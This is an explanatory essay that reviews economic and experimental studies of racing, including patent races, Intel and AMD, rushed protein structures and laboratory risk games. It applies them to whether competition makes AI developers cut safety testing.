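These percentages measure how often firms invent the same thing at about the same time, which isn't necessarily racing. Thompson and Kuhn acknowledge in a footnote that some of the firms were presumably unaware that they were racing. A development that affects two firms, such as a new chip, can lead them to the same invention independently. The method also misses any race in which one firm gives up before filing for a patent. So the true share of patents in races could be higher or lower than 10 percent, and the difference between computers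 and biotechnology may have little to do with how hard firms compete.

Thompson and Kuhn have stronger evidence about the prize. When firms filed within six months of each other, chance seems largely to have decided who was first, since the 100 firms with the most patents won about half of their races. Winners and losers were therefore similar enough to compare. Winners were 11 percent more likely than losers to do follow-on research and did 14 percent more of it. Thompson and Kuhn measured follow-on research by how often firms cited their own earlier patents, so part of the difference could reflect citation habits. But the winners' later patents were also closer in content to the original invention.

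Losing a patent race rarely did a firm serious harm. About two-thirds of the losers still got a patent, though with narrower claims. Winning a single race also had no detectable effect on a firm's total research spending or profits, because large firms win some races and lose others. Firms have less reason to cut corners when the runner-up also gets something valuable.

### Whether a monopolist would innovate more slowly

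Racing is defined by comparison with a firm that has no close rival, and economists have long disagreed about how fast such a firm would innovate. Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that innovation is faster in concentrated markets, while Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that it is slower. Comparisons between industries haven't settled the question, partly because industries differ in so many other ways.

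Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, instead studied a single industry, processors for personal computers. Intel and AMD sold about 95 percent of these processors, and their speed doubled roughly every seven quarters. Goettler and Gordon used prices, market shares, speeds and research budgets from 1993 to 2004 to estimate how much buyers cared about speed and price, and how effectively each firm turned research spending into better chips. They then built a model in which the firms choose prices and research budgets while buyers decide when to upgrade. They removed AMD from the model and simulated the industry again.

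The table shows the results. One improvement means a 20 percent gain in the quality of the best chip. Prices are in year-2000 dollars, and research spending covers the whole industry.

| Simulated industry | Improvements per quarter | Average price | Research spending per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel and AMD | 0.599 | $194 | $830 million |
| Intel and an identical twin | 0.501 | $147 | $652 million |
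| Intel alone | 0.624 | $297 | $1,672 million |
| A planner maximizing the total benefit to buyers and firms | 0.869 | $44 | $6,672 million |

Without AMD, chips would have improved 4.2 percent faster, mainly because processors last a long time. In 2004, 82 percent of PC purchases were replacements, so Intel would still have had to persuade people to replace the chips it had already sold them by offering much better ones. It could also have charged more, which would have made each upgrade more profitable. A competitor identical to Intel would have slowed progress, because a price war would have left Intel with less to gain from each improvement.

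Buyers would still have been about $12 billion a year worse off without AMD, because prices would have risen by 50 percent. Research spending would have doubled to produce that 4.2 percent gain in speed, so a research budget is a poor measure of how fast a technology is improving.

If these estimates are right, AMD did not make Intel hurry, even though the industry showed the usual signs of a race. The firms launched new products nearly every quarter, spent heavily on research and sometimes overtook each other.

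The main weakness is that the number of firms never changed during those 12 years, so Goettler and Gordon couldn't observe Intel without AMD and had to rely on their model. The difference they found between the industry with AMD and without it is also small, at 0.025 improvements per quarter. The model's error is larger than that, since Intel makes 0.597 improvements per quarter in the model and made 0.557 in reality. The comparison could still be right, because both simulations may be off by a similar amount, but the direction of such a small effect is uncertain.

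Goettler and Gordon find that competition would instead speed up innovation if first-time buyers arrived quickly enough, because a monopolist would then depend less on selling upgrades, or if buyers cared a great deal about quality and little about price. Two identical firms also innovate 11 percent faster than a monopolist when they can copy each other only about 40 percent as easily as Intel and AMD could.

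The study gives a specific reason why a firm with no rivals might hurry, and shows that this reason could outweigh the pressure from a competitor. It doesn't establish that monopolists innovate faster in general.

### Applying the results to AI

Intel's reason for hurrying applies only partly to AI. AI developers mostly charge by the month or by usage, so a satisfied customer keeps paying even if no better model appears. An AI developer without rivals would therefore have less need to outdo its own old products than Intel did. It would also have many first-time customers, and Goettler and Gordon's results suggest that competition matters more in a growing market. Both differences make an AI developer more likely to slow down if its rivals disappeared. The size of that effect is unknown because nobody has estimated a comparable model for AI.

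Copying also seems to be faster in AI, as the four months between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 suggest. In Goettler and Gordon's simulations of two identical chipmakers, easy copying keeps the firms level or one step apart most of the time, and they take turns in the lead. A firm that loses the lead can soon regain it, so firms have less reason to fight for it. Being ahead is worth $75 billion more than being behind when copying is easy, and over $300 billion more when firms can't copy at all. The frequent lead changes among AI models could therefore mean that a lead is worth little, even though they look like a sign of intense racing.

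Making copying harder doesn't always speed up progress, however. When the simulated firms can't copy at all, they compete hard at first, but eventually one falls so far behind that it stops investing, and the leader then slows down. AI could follow a similar path if one developer used its models to improve the next ones so quickly that nobody could catch up. Developers who expected that outcome would have good reason to race beforehand, because losing the lead would be permanent.

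Cockburn and Henderson's study would be difficult to repeat with AI developers. The drug companies worked on many diseases, and the prospects for treating one could improve while those for another stayed the same. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and they rely on similar chips and methods. A new technique can improve almost everything they make, which leaves few unaffected projects to compare.

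Budgets are another obstacle, because AI developers don't publish what they spend on each project. Total research spending at a company such as Google covers much besides its most advanced models. Someone with access to internal records could compare products, for example by checking whether a developer moved staff from video generation to programming tools after a rival's programming tool improved. They would also need a separate measure of how promising each product was, as Hill and Stein had for their scientific projects. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether the developer was responding to the rival or to a good opportunity that the rival's success had revealed.

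These industries differ from AI most in the harm they can do to outsiders. A faulty disk drive mostly harms its buyer, and governments require companies to test drugs before selling them. None of the four studies measured safety work.

Harm to outsiders also changes how much speed is desirable. In Goettler and Gordon's model, which includes no such harm, the planner would improve chips 45 percent faster than Intel and AMD do. Including harm can make the planner slower than the firms, as it does in Qi's model of AI releases.

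## Protein structures: separating a project's promise from competition

Company records rarely show how promising a project looked in advance or how carefully people carried it out. Structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, has good data on both. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these data to test whether competition makes scientists rush their most important projects and do them badly.

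### Measuring quality, promise and competition

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Researchers need to know the shape to understand what the protein does or to design drugs that attach to it. Most of them determine the shape with X-rays. They grow a crystal of the protein, which takes trial and error and often luck, then fire X-rays at it, record the resulting pattern of spots, and adjust a model of the protein's atoms until it fits the pattern. A team in a hurry can settle for a poor crystal or stop adjusting the model too soon.

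Most journals require researchers to submit their structures to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that calculates or checks several measures of quality. Hill and Stein combined three of them: how fine a detail the X-rays reveal (the resolution), how well the model predicts the tenth of the data that the team set aside, and how much of the chain bends at implausible angles. A team can't raise these scores by exaggerating, and the scores don't depend on the protein's importance. Low scores have practical consequences because drug designers generally need a resolution of 2.5 angstroms (a quarter of a billionth of a meter) or better. About 35 percent of the structures from university and company labs fell short of that.

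To measure promise, Hill and Stein used only facts that scientists could have known before starting a project, such as the type of protein, the species it came from, the gene that codes for it and the number of papers already written about it. They used a statistical method to select the useful facts from more than 4,000 and predict how often other researchers would cite each structure in its first three years. Predicted citations were high for human proteins and heavily studied proteins. The predictions explain only about 18 percent of the variation in citations, but they need to match what scientists expected, which is easier than matching the actual citations. Random errors in the predictions would make promise look less important than it is.

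Hill and Stein count two teams as being in a priority race if they worked on the same or a very similar protein and the second team submitted its structure before the first team's became public, so the second can't have copied the first. The archive normally releases every structure within a year, so the data include teams that lost and never published a paper. Teams that gave up before submitting a structure don't appear.

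The archive also records when each team collected its X-ray data and when it submitted its structure. The time between those dates covers the team's work on the model and the paper, but not the months or years spent growing crystals. Hill and Stein are therefore more cautious about their results on speed than on quality.

### How promise leads to racing

In Hill and Stein's model, two scientists have the same idea for a project, and each decides how much to invest in getting it started. A scientist who gets it started then decides how long to work before publishing, without knowing whether the other has started too. A more important protein brings a larger reward, so both scientists invest more and each is more likely to face a rival. Each then publishes sooner for fear of coming second.

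The rule for when to stop is the same as in the testing-time model, with a delay cost r and a pre-emption cost h. The proofs by Hill and Stein show where h comes from. In simplified notation:

h = gd / (Δ(2 − gd))

Here g is the chance that a rival has started, and d is the share of the credit that a scientist loses by coming second. The rival may have begun up to Δ (delta) months earlier or later than the scientist, and every date in that range is equally likely.

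In another paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein found that teams that came second received 21 percent fewer citations. Suppose d is 0.2 and Δ is 10 months. If promise raises the chance of a rival from 20 to 80 percent, h rises from about 0.2 to 0.9 percent a month. With a delay cost of 1 percent a month and a τ of four months, the formula for testing time gives 12.3 months of work at the lower chance of a rival and 10.7 at the higher, so even a modest penalty for coming second can shorten a project by more than a month and a half.

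As in the testing-time model, a larger reward shortens the work only by attracting rivals, so the haste can't be divided into fixed shares due to promise and competition. Suppose a team spends 12 months on any protein if being first brings no extra credit. When being first does bring extra credit, the team still spends 12 months on an obscure protein, because nobody else wants it, but only 10 on an important one. It would take 12 months on the important protein too if that protein were obscure or if being first brought no extra credit, so the whole two-month reduction depends on each cause.

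This still counts as racing, because the team would slow down if its rival disappeared and nothing else changed. Similarly, a discovery that makes AI more profitable could attract new developers, who would then make the existing ones hurry. So releases that speed up after a technical breakthrough could still be the result of racing, even if the breakthrough prompted it.

### Results for promising proteins

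Hill and Stein's main sample contains 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind. University and company labs produced 16,215 of them. Among these, Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of promise with those at the 10th:

- The promising proteins were about 4 percentage points more likely to be in a priority race, an increase of about 60 percent from a base of 6 percent.
- Teams submitted them about two and a half months sooner, compared with a typical time of 1.8 years for the less promising ones.
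- Their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would take an average structure down to about the 24th percentile.

When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, quality still fell by about 0.5 standard deviations as promise rose, so careless scientists preferring famous proteins can't fully explain the drop. The difference in speed became smaller in this comparison and was no longer statistically significant. Quality also fell with promise among structures published in the same journal, so lower standards at some journals don't fully explain the drop either.

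Important proteins may also be harder to work with. Large proteins generally get lower scores, but accounting for size reduced the estimated effect of promise by only about 10 percent. Size is an imperfect measure of difficulty, however, because a single amino acid can determine whether a protein forms good crystals.

### A comparison group with less to gain from being first

To account for difficulty they couldn't measure, Hill and Stein compared structural-genomics groups with other labs. Both use the same basic methods on the same kinds of molecule, but the structural-genomics groups are publicly funded and try to cover as wide a range of proteins as possible, to help other researchers work out related structures. They publish papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other labs, which suggests that they care less about getting credit first.

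Comparing the two groups' average quality would prove little, because genomics groups tend to choose smaller and less-studied proteins. Hill and Stein instead compared how much quality changes in each group as promise rises. An example with invented scores out of 100 shows why this helps:

| | Obscure protein | Important protein | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genomics group | 84 | 78 | −6 |
| University lab | 80 | 64 | −16 |

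Suppose important proteins are harder, which lowers everyone's score by 6 points, and rushing lowers the university lab's score by another 10. The university lab's score then drops by 16 points and the genomics group's by 6, and the difference of 10 is the effect of rushing. The genomics group's 4-point advantage on obscure proteins doesn't affect the answer, because it raises both of that group's scores equally.

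The real estimates follow the same pattern. They again compare the 90th percentile of promise with the 10th:

| Change as promise rises | Genomics groups | Other labs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from X-ray data to submission | 1.8 months longer | 2.5 months shorter | 4.3 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | −0.26 | −0.65 | −0.39 |

If difficulty affects both groups equally, competition explains 0.39 of the 0.65 drop in other labs. Hill and Stein consider this a conservative estimate because genomics groups do publish some papers and may race a little, so part of the remaining 0.26 may also be due to competition. The calculation separates competition from difficulty, but it doesn't divide the haste between competition and opportunity, since the protein's promise attracts the rivals.

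At every level of promise, genomics groups submitted their structures sooner than other labs, by more than a year on average, partly because they seldom wrote a paper first. They also did better work on promising proteins. Someone who looked only at submission dates might have wrongly concluded that the genomics groups were racing.

### Whether the two groups are really comparable

The subtraction fails if rising promise affects the two groups differently for some reason other than competition. The most serious possibility is that they handle difficult proteins differently. A genomics group that wants to cover many proteins can drop one that forms poor crystals and try the next, but a university lab that has spent three years on a famous protein may publish a low-resolution structure rather than nothing. The quality of the university labs' structures would then fall more steeply with promise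 even if the labs had no rivals.

Read and Kleywegt (2009), in *Case-controlled structure validation*, similarly suggest that genomics groups may apply stricter criteria for continuing a project. But persistence with difficult proteins doesn't explain why other labs finish promising ones sooner. Larger teams might explain the speed, since promising structures have slightly more authors, but extra staff shouldn't make the work worse. Competition explains both the speed and the lower quality, though a combination of other causes could too.

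Genomics groups also leave out more of the parts of a protein that are hard to see. Read and Kleywegt found that models from one large consortium included 90.4 percent of the protein, compared with 95.0 percent for similar structures from elsewhere. Leaving out uncertain parts can improve the score for implausible angles, but it can't improve the resolution, where the two groups' slopes differed most.

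Read and Kleywegt's main finding was that genomics structures were very similar in quality to other structures of the same resolution, size and date. This does not necessarily contradict Hill and Stein's result. A team that rushes may settle for a poor crystal and therefore a worse resolution, and matching on resolution removes that part of the damage from the comparison. Read and Kleywegt also compared averages, while Hill and Stein's argument depends on how quality changes with a project's promise.

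A larger study, *On the evolution of the quality of macromolecular models in the PDB* (Brzezinski, Dauter and colleagues, 2020), ranked 141,154 structures by quality against those of similar resolution already in the archive. Genomics structures ranked at the 63.7th percentile on average, compared with 58.6 for all structures. This suggests that genomics groups work carefully, but it doesn't show that a lack of competition is the reason.

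Genomics groups were under pressure too. Read and Kleywegt recall worries in 2004 that demands for productivity would lower these groups' standards. If those demands affected obscure and important proteins equally, their effect would cancel out in the comparison of slopes, as the 4-point advantage does in the example.

### Testing the fear of a rival

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they asked scientists to imagine a project and varied the competition by randomly changing its description. Among 309 structural biologists, those who expected to publish in a top journal put the chance of a rival team at 72 percent, while those who expected to publish in a mid-ranking journal put it at 57 percent. This supports the first part of the mechanism, that scientists expect more competition on more promising projects.

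In a second question, some respondents read that a rival was very unlikely (less than a 10 percent chance) and others that one was very likely (more than 90 percent). The first group said they would take 17 months to finish, and the second said 11. Hill and Stein also asked respondents whether they would do six kinds of checks, such as repeating key experiments or reviewing their analysis, and counted a yes as one point and a maybe as half a point. The total was 3.4 percent lower in the group told that a rival was likely.

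Competition thus cut the planned time by about a third but removed few of the planned checks. Plans for additional experiments clearly dropped, but there was no statistically significant drop in plans to repeat the main experiment or review computer code. The true effect on care may be larger, because scientists may not like to admit that they would skip a check, and the questions didn't cover how thoroughly they would do each one.

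The pattern extended beyond structural biology. Hill and Stein contacted nearly 100,000 researchers and used 8,237 responses from several sciences. Respondents in every field said they would finish sooner if a rival was likely, and in most fields they said they would do fewer checks. The experiment is good evidence that expecting a rival causes haste, because respondents were randomly assigned the descriptions they read. But it measured intentions, and fewer than one in ten of the people contacted gave a usable response.

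One result from the archive fits less well. Structures that turned out to be in a priority race reached the archive about five months sooner than others, but their quality was no lower. Hill and Stein point out that scientists respond to the fear of a rival, and that an actual race is only a rough measure of that fear. But a rough measure should also have hidden much of the difference in speed. Perhaps two teams are more likely to finish together when a protein forms good crystals, and the better crystals would offset the damage done by rushing.

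Hill and Stein tried to avoid this problem by comparing human proteins with those of other species. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, probably because of their medical uses. They were also slightly smaller, which should make them easier to work with. Yet teams submitted their structures about two months sooner, and the quality of those structures was about 0.2 standard deviations lower. This supports the competition explanation, as long as human proteins aren't harder to work with for reasons other than size.

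### What the rushing cost

Other scientists later improved many of the rushed structures. The best later versions closed about 75 percent of the gap that Hill and Stein attribute to competition, but they took an average of 4.1 years to appear. They were also expensive, since improving a structure usually means growing a new crystal and starting again. Assuming a cost of $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. Other assumptions about the cost per structure widen the range to $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion.

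The higher estimates are probably too high. They include every repeated structure, even those no better than the original, but researchers also repeat structures for reasons other than improving on the original, such as seeing how a drug attaches to the protein. The lower estimates include only repeats that improved on the original, so they are more credible. Even these are based on the assumption that the first team would have done the job properly without competition.

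Rushing may still have had benefits. A rough structure that appears early can be useful, and competition may encourage scientists to work harder. Hill and Stein therefore don't claim to know how much competition would be best for science.

### What an equivalent study of AI would need

An AI version of the study would need developers that face the same technology but have less to gain from being first. A publicly funded laboratory with as many chips and as much expertise as OpenAI or Anthropic would be ideal, provided its funding didn't depend on launching early. A university group with a hundredth of the computing power wouldn't be a suitable comparison, because it has different technical opportunities. Researchers could also compare models within one company, much as Lerner did with disk drives that firms made for their own use. If more promising models got less safety work when they were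 sold to the public, but not when they were used only by staff, competition for customers would be a likely cause. But staff models can help build the next public one, so they wouldn't be entirely free of competitive pressure.

The study would also need a quality score for safety work. One option would be for outsiders to plant hidden faults in a model and count how many the developer's tests catch. Every developer would face similar faults, and none could improve its score by writing a more flattering report. Days of testing would be a poor measure because better tools can give more assurance in less time, and so would the number of dangerous abilities found, because a more capable model may have more of them. The planted-fault score would still need a comparison group, because more capable models might be harder to test, just as some proteins are harder to crystallize.

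Promise would also be hard to measure. Hill and Stein studied thousands of separate proteins, while a frontier developer trains only a few major models a year, and each serves many purposes. Researchers might get more cases by studying individual features or uses, but they would need to see internal forecasts written before the work began. They would also need to know when training ended and when testing started, and they can't learn either from a public launch date.

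Another approach would be to see what happens when the reward for being first changes. Some journals, including eLife and PLOS Biology, have promised not to penalize a paper because a rival published similar work shortly before. That reduces the credit lost by coming second (d) without making any protein's structure easier to determine or more important. An AI equivalent might be a large customer that promised to wait and test several developers' models before choosing one. If developers then tested their models more thoroughly, with the same technology and the same amount of money at stake, the reward for being first had probably been making them race.

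## Laboratory experiments on competition and risk

Hill and Stein asked scientists to imagine a rival and say what they would do. In a laboratory, researchers can give people real rivals and pay them according to their choices. The stakes are small, but the researchers control the technology, the prize and the competition, which nobody can do with AI companies.

### A game of safe and unsafe development

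Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up online participants, each representing a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe also earned 1.4 more points, whatever the rival chose. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a game lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

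However, only players who won or tied risked a setback, in which they would lose everything they had earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Under the 60 percent cap, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely under the 90 percent cap than under the 60 percent cap. They also expected people's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how they played. The results supported neither prediction. Participants chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time under both caps.

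The figure was 64 percent under the 10 percent cap, which the researchers added later. But 69 percent of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the group with the 60 percent cap, so the lower risk may not be the only reason for the difference.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the data, which gives weaker evidence than testing a prediction made in advance. Their main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Most clearly, people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the fullest regression the coefficient is 0.607, meaning a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8. Someone with a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after a rival's Safe move would have about a 65 percent chance after an Unsafe one.

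The size of this effect is uncertain. The type of regression the researchers planned in advance allows for some pairs playing Unsafe more than others throughout. It gives a coefficient of only 0.28, which multiplies the odds by 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance. This estimate may be too low, because two people who provoked each other early on would look like a pair that simply preferred Unsafe.

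The evidence that falling behind matters is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest regression, being one step further ahead cut a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but only when both players had just chosen Safe. This effect was not statistically significant when the regression left out players' first-round choices. When both had just chosen Unsafe, the coefficients imply that a lead slightly raised the odds of choosing Unsafe again.

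A player's position is also hard to interpret because a player can get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival. Leaders therefore tend to be people who prefer Unsafe, which could hide any caution that a lead brings. The experiment gives only weak support to Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that a developer becomes more careful as it pulls ahead. That assumption matters for safety policies that depend on a lead.

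The most important limit is that everyone had a rival under the same rules, so the study can't compare racing with working alone. If people playing alone would also choose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, having a rival adds nothing to the average, whereas if they would choose it 10 percent of the time, rivalry causes most of the risk-taking. The study does show how people respond to a rival's conduct and position, but Fernández Domingos and Han point out that copying a partner's last move is also common in repeated games that aren't races.

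### Gathering less evidence to be first

In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, Tiokhin and Derex (2019) included people without a rival. The 260 participants, all Arizona State University students, saw grids of 25 black tiles, each hiding yellow or blue, and guessed which color was more common. They could uncover one tile per second, and each tile made a correct guess more likely. They gained 15 cents for a correct guess and lost 15 cents for a wrong one.

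Students without a rival had 20 minutes to work through as many grids as they liked. The others competed against a recording of an earlier student who had played alone. If the earlier student had already guessed correctly, a slower competitor neither gained nor lost anything.

Students with a rival uncovered 3.7 fewer tiles per grid than students without one, and they were 7 percentage points less likely to guess correctly. Tiokhin and Derex chose their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, so this is stronger evidence than a pattern found afterward.

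Tiokhin and Derex also tested whether competition would make people work harder instead of less carefully. They made half of the students solve an arithmetic problem before uncovering each tile, so that a student could gain time by calculating faster. In this group, students with a rival calculated no faster than those without one. They uncovered 3.1 fewer tiles, and their accuracy was again 7 points lower. Earlier experiments had found that competition increases effort. Tiokhin and Derex suggest that it may not have done so here because guessing early was the easier way to win.

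Taking longer also affected the two groups differently. For students playing alone, every extra second on one grid left less time for the next. Students with a rival played a fixed set of grids, so taking longer cost them no money unless the rival guessed first. This should have made the students with a rival more careful, but they were less careful. The effect of rivalry alone may therefore be larger than 3.7 tiles, unless these students were hurrying to leave. The rival was also a recording that couldn't react to the student, so the experiment can't show how far two live rivals would push each other.

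A later experiment found a larger drop in sampling under competition. Frey (2020), in *Decisions from experience*, had 277 online participants choose between two options with uncertain payoffs. They could first draw as many sample payoffs as they liked. In the competitive version, the first player to stop drawing chose an option and the other player got the remaining one. People drew about 14 samples when alone and about four when they had a rival.

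Frey also varied how much careful search helped. In one setting, a few samples were enough to find the better option. In two others, payoffs included rare extremes, so a few samples often made the worse option look better. The setting made little difference to how many samples people drew, whether or not they had a rival. They may not have recognized which setting they were in, since they could learn this only from the samples.

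Frey's design built on *Rivals in the dark* (Phillips, Hertwig and colleagues, 2014), in which competition cut the median number of samples from 18 to one. The study's simulations showed that a very short search makes sense for someone who expects rivals to choose quickly, so the haste wasn't necessarily a mistake.

### Rivals and the return to waiting

An older experiment comes closest to separating racing from opportunity. In *Preemption Games*, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008) showed 72 students an investment whose value fluctuated on a screen but tended to rise. A student could take it at any time and earn its value minus a private cost of 50 to 80 points. The investment could also vanish at any moment, so even a student without rivals had a reason not to wait too long.

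Each student played some rounds alone and others in groups of three, where the first to invest took everything. For half the students, the investment grew faster but tended to vanish sooner, which made waiting less worthwhile overall. The table shows the median value at which students invested.

| | Waiting pays less | Waiting pays more |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | About 80 | About 87 |
| With two rivals | 66–67 | 66–67 |

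Students who were alone waited longer in the setting where waiting paid more, but students with rivals invested early in both settings. Removing the rivals would therefore raise the median by about 13 points in one setting and 20 in the other.

In the testing-time model, too, the delay cost matters less when a rival is close. With no rival and a τ of four weeks, raising the delay cost from 1 to 5 percent a week cuts testing from 13.0 weeks to 7.2. If a rival adds a 50 percent weekly risk of pre-emption, the same increase cuts testing only from 1.6 weeks to 1.5. When rivals are very close, release dates may reveal little about how quickly a developer would move without competition.

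All the students played alone before they faced rivals, so practice could explain part of the difference. But another set of solo rounds at the end gave similar, though noisier, results. As the competitive rounds went on, students accepted smaller and smaller profits, so experience made them hurry more. The experiment measured only when students invested. Investing early meant a smaller profit, and there was no safety work to skip.

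### From students to companies

Companies face the same incentive to check less when a rival is close. Students and online participants responded to it within minutes, even when mistakes cost them money, so companies with far more information about their rivals probably respond to it too.

The size of the response is much harder to apply to companies. A company has lawyers who worry about lawsuits, safety staff whose job is to object, and a board that can delay a launch, but also investors and sales staff who gain from launching early. In the games, each player decides alone, so the results can't show which of these groups would prevail.

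Companies also have options that the students lacked, such as hiring more testers or negotiating with a rival. With these options, moving faster could reduce a company's assurance less than it reduced the students' accuracy. Tiokhin and Derex similarly note that real scientists can respond to competition in more ways than their game allowed.

The small prizes may matter less than they seem to, since prize size has no direct effect in the testing-time model. A more serious difference from AI development is that rushing in all of these games risked only the players' own money, while an unsafe AI model could harm outsiders.

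Competition may have only a small effect on how people treat others. In a much larger project, *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023), 45 research teams each designed an experiment on the question. Each experiment compared a group with competition to a group without it, and most measured cheating, generosity or gifts to charity. Across 18,123 participants, competition made behavior worse by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

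The effect of competition varied widely between experimental designs. The standard deviation of the true effects was about 0.17, twice the size of the average effect. If those effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behavior in about three designs out of ten. A single game therefore isn't enough to tell how much less careful competition would make an AI company, especially when the harm falls on others.

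Competition may also make people less willing to share what they know. In *The Effects of Competition and Scarcity on Interpersonal Communication in Organizations*, group members exchanged information less often when they were offered a small bonus for outperforming others, even though free exchange raised their earnings by more than the bonus. If AI developers behave the same way, competition could reduce safety by leading them to keep useful test results secret, even if nobody skips a test.

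### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies both the presence of a rival and the reward for speed while measuring how careful participants are. Fernández Domingos and Han's game could be adapted to do this with a few changes. Some participants would play alone and receive 50 points for finishing, which is the average prize per player in the race. Anderson and colleagues made a similar adjustment by paying three times as much per point when three students competed.

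The experimenters would also vary how many more points Unsafe earns than Safe, perhaps 1.4 a round for some players and 10 for others. Under the 60 percent cap, a solo player who cared only about money would never choose Unsafe for an extra 1.4 points in a nine-round game. For an extra 10 points, the same player would respond to the opportunity by choosing Unsafe in about half of the rounds.

Another group would play alone but watch someone else's moves, which would not affect their earnings. This would separate the effect of racing from the effect of copying. The table gives invented results for the share of Unsafe choices.

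| | Unsafe pays 1.4 points more | Unsafe pays 10 points more |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 20% | 50% |
| Alone, watching another player | 25% | 50% |
| With a rival | 55% | 60% |

In this example, competing with someone instead of watching them raises Unsafe play by 30 percentage points when the reward for speed is small and by 10 points when it is large. The three rows would be the same if opportunity were the only cause, whereas racing alone would make the two columns the same, with only the bottom row higher.

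To measure the effect of rivalry, an experiment needs to observe solo players rather than only calculate what they should do. Anderson and colleagues' students mostly invested earlier than they would have under the best solo strategy, even when they had no rivals. Comparing the students who had rivals with that strategy would therefore have attributed to rivalry some haste that also occurred without it.

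The same experiment could test whether a company's structure affects how it responds to a rival. Each player could be replaced by a team of three, including one person who earns money only by preventing setbacks and can veto an Unsafe move. A setback could take money from a charity instead of from the team. If teams with a veto responded less to a rival than individuals did, experiments on individuals probably overstate how much safety a company with a similar veto would give up.

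## How far technical returns explain the pace of AI

An experimenter can set the payoff for moving fast, for example at 1.4 extra points a round, but researchers studying AI developers have to infer it from the gains that computing power brings, the prices of models and how quickly models improve.

### What more computing power buys

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how much a model improves when its developer trains it with more computing power. The usual yardstick is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word in unfamiliar text. Suppose loss L depends on computing power C as follows:

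L = 3 · C^(−0.05)

If a model trained with one unit of computing power has a loss of 3.00, ten units would lower the loss to 2.67 and 100 units to 2.38. Each tenfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by the same 11 percent. The starting loss is invented, but this rate of improvement is close to one that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020.

The formula predicts improvement, but not whether it will be profitable. The return to scaling is what the improvement earns minus the cost of the extra computing power. If a unit of computing power costs $10 million, going from ten units to 100 costs an extra $900 million. That is worthwhile only if the better model earns at least $900 million more, perhaps because it can write working software and the worse one can't.

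Developers have kept increasing their spending on training. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. The performance per dollar of AI chips has grown only about 1.5-fold a year since 2023, so a developer with a fixed budget would have fallen far behind the growth in computing power.

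### The developers' own account

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of Kaplan's co-authors, attributes the rise in spending mainly to technical opportunity. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that AI's abilities had improved smoothly for years as developers added computing power and training tasks, even when the public thought progress had stalled. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he traced this idea to a document he wrote in 2017. He said reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and earns a reward for success, now brings similarly predictable gains.

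Amodei also told Patel that Anthropic didn't buy even more computing power because the bills could bankrupt the company if revenue arrived a year later than expected. The same risk would limit spending by a developer with no rivals.

Amodei has an interest in persuading investors that scaling pays, but the growth of spending and revenue roughly fits his account. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that spending on computing power grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that revenue has grown about tenfold a year at Anthropic and three- to fourfold at OpenAI. If fear of rivals were pushing developers to spend far more than customer demand justified, spending would probably grow faster than revenue.

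This is weaker evidence than it looks, because growth rates don't show whether a company earns more than it spends. Its spending can stay at twice its revenue while both triple every year. Amodei also wrote in his essay that if one company declined to build powerful AI, others would build it nearly as fast, which sounds more like an argument about racing.

### How fast prices are falling

The price of using AI is another measure of technical opportunity. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering math, science and games over three years. The price fell by 47 percent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. For example, scoring 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents.

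The rate depends heavily on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold a year for one set of math problems and 3.2-fold for another.

Competition can also push prices down without any technical progress. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance falls by 66 percent per quarter at first but by only 32 percent per quarter two years later. They suggest that the first developer to reach that level can briefly charge extra, until competition and better technology bring the price down. A reader, Nils Lehr, commented on their article that investors' money lets AI companies sell at a loss.

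Changes in developers' markups cannot account for the whole fall in prices. Even if developers used to charge ten times their costs and now charge a tenth of them, a deliberately extreme assumption, that change would have cut prices only 100-fold. A 13-fold annual fall adds up to about 2,200-fold over three years, so costs would still have had to fall about 22-fold. Technical progress has therefore been fast even on this assumption, though competition between developers may have encouraged the research behind it.

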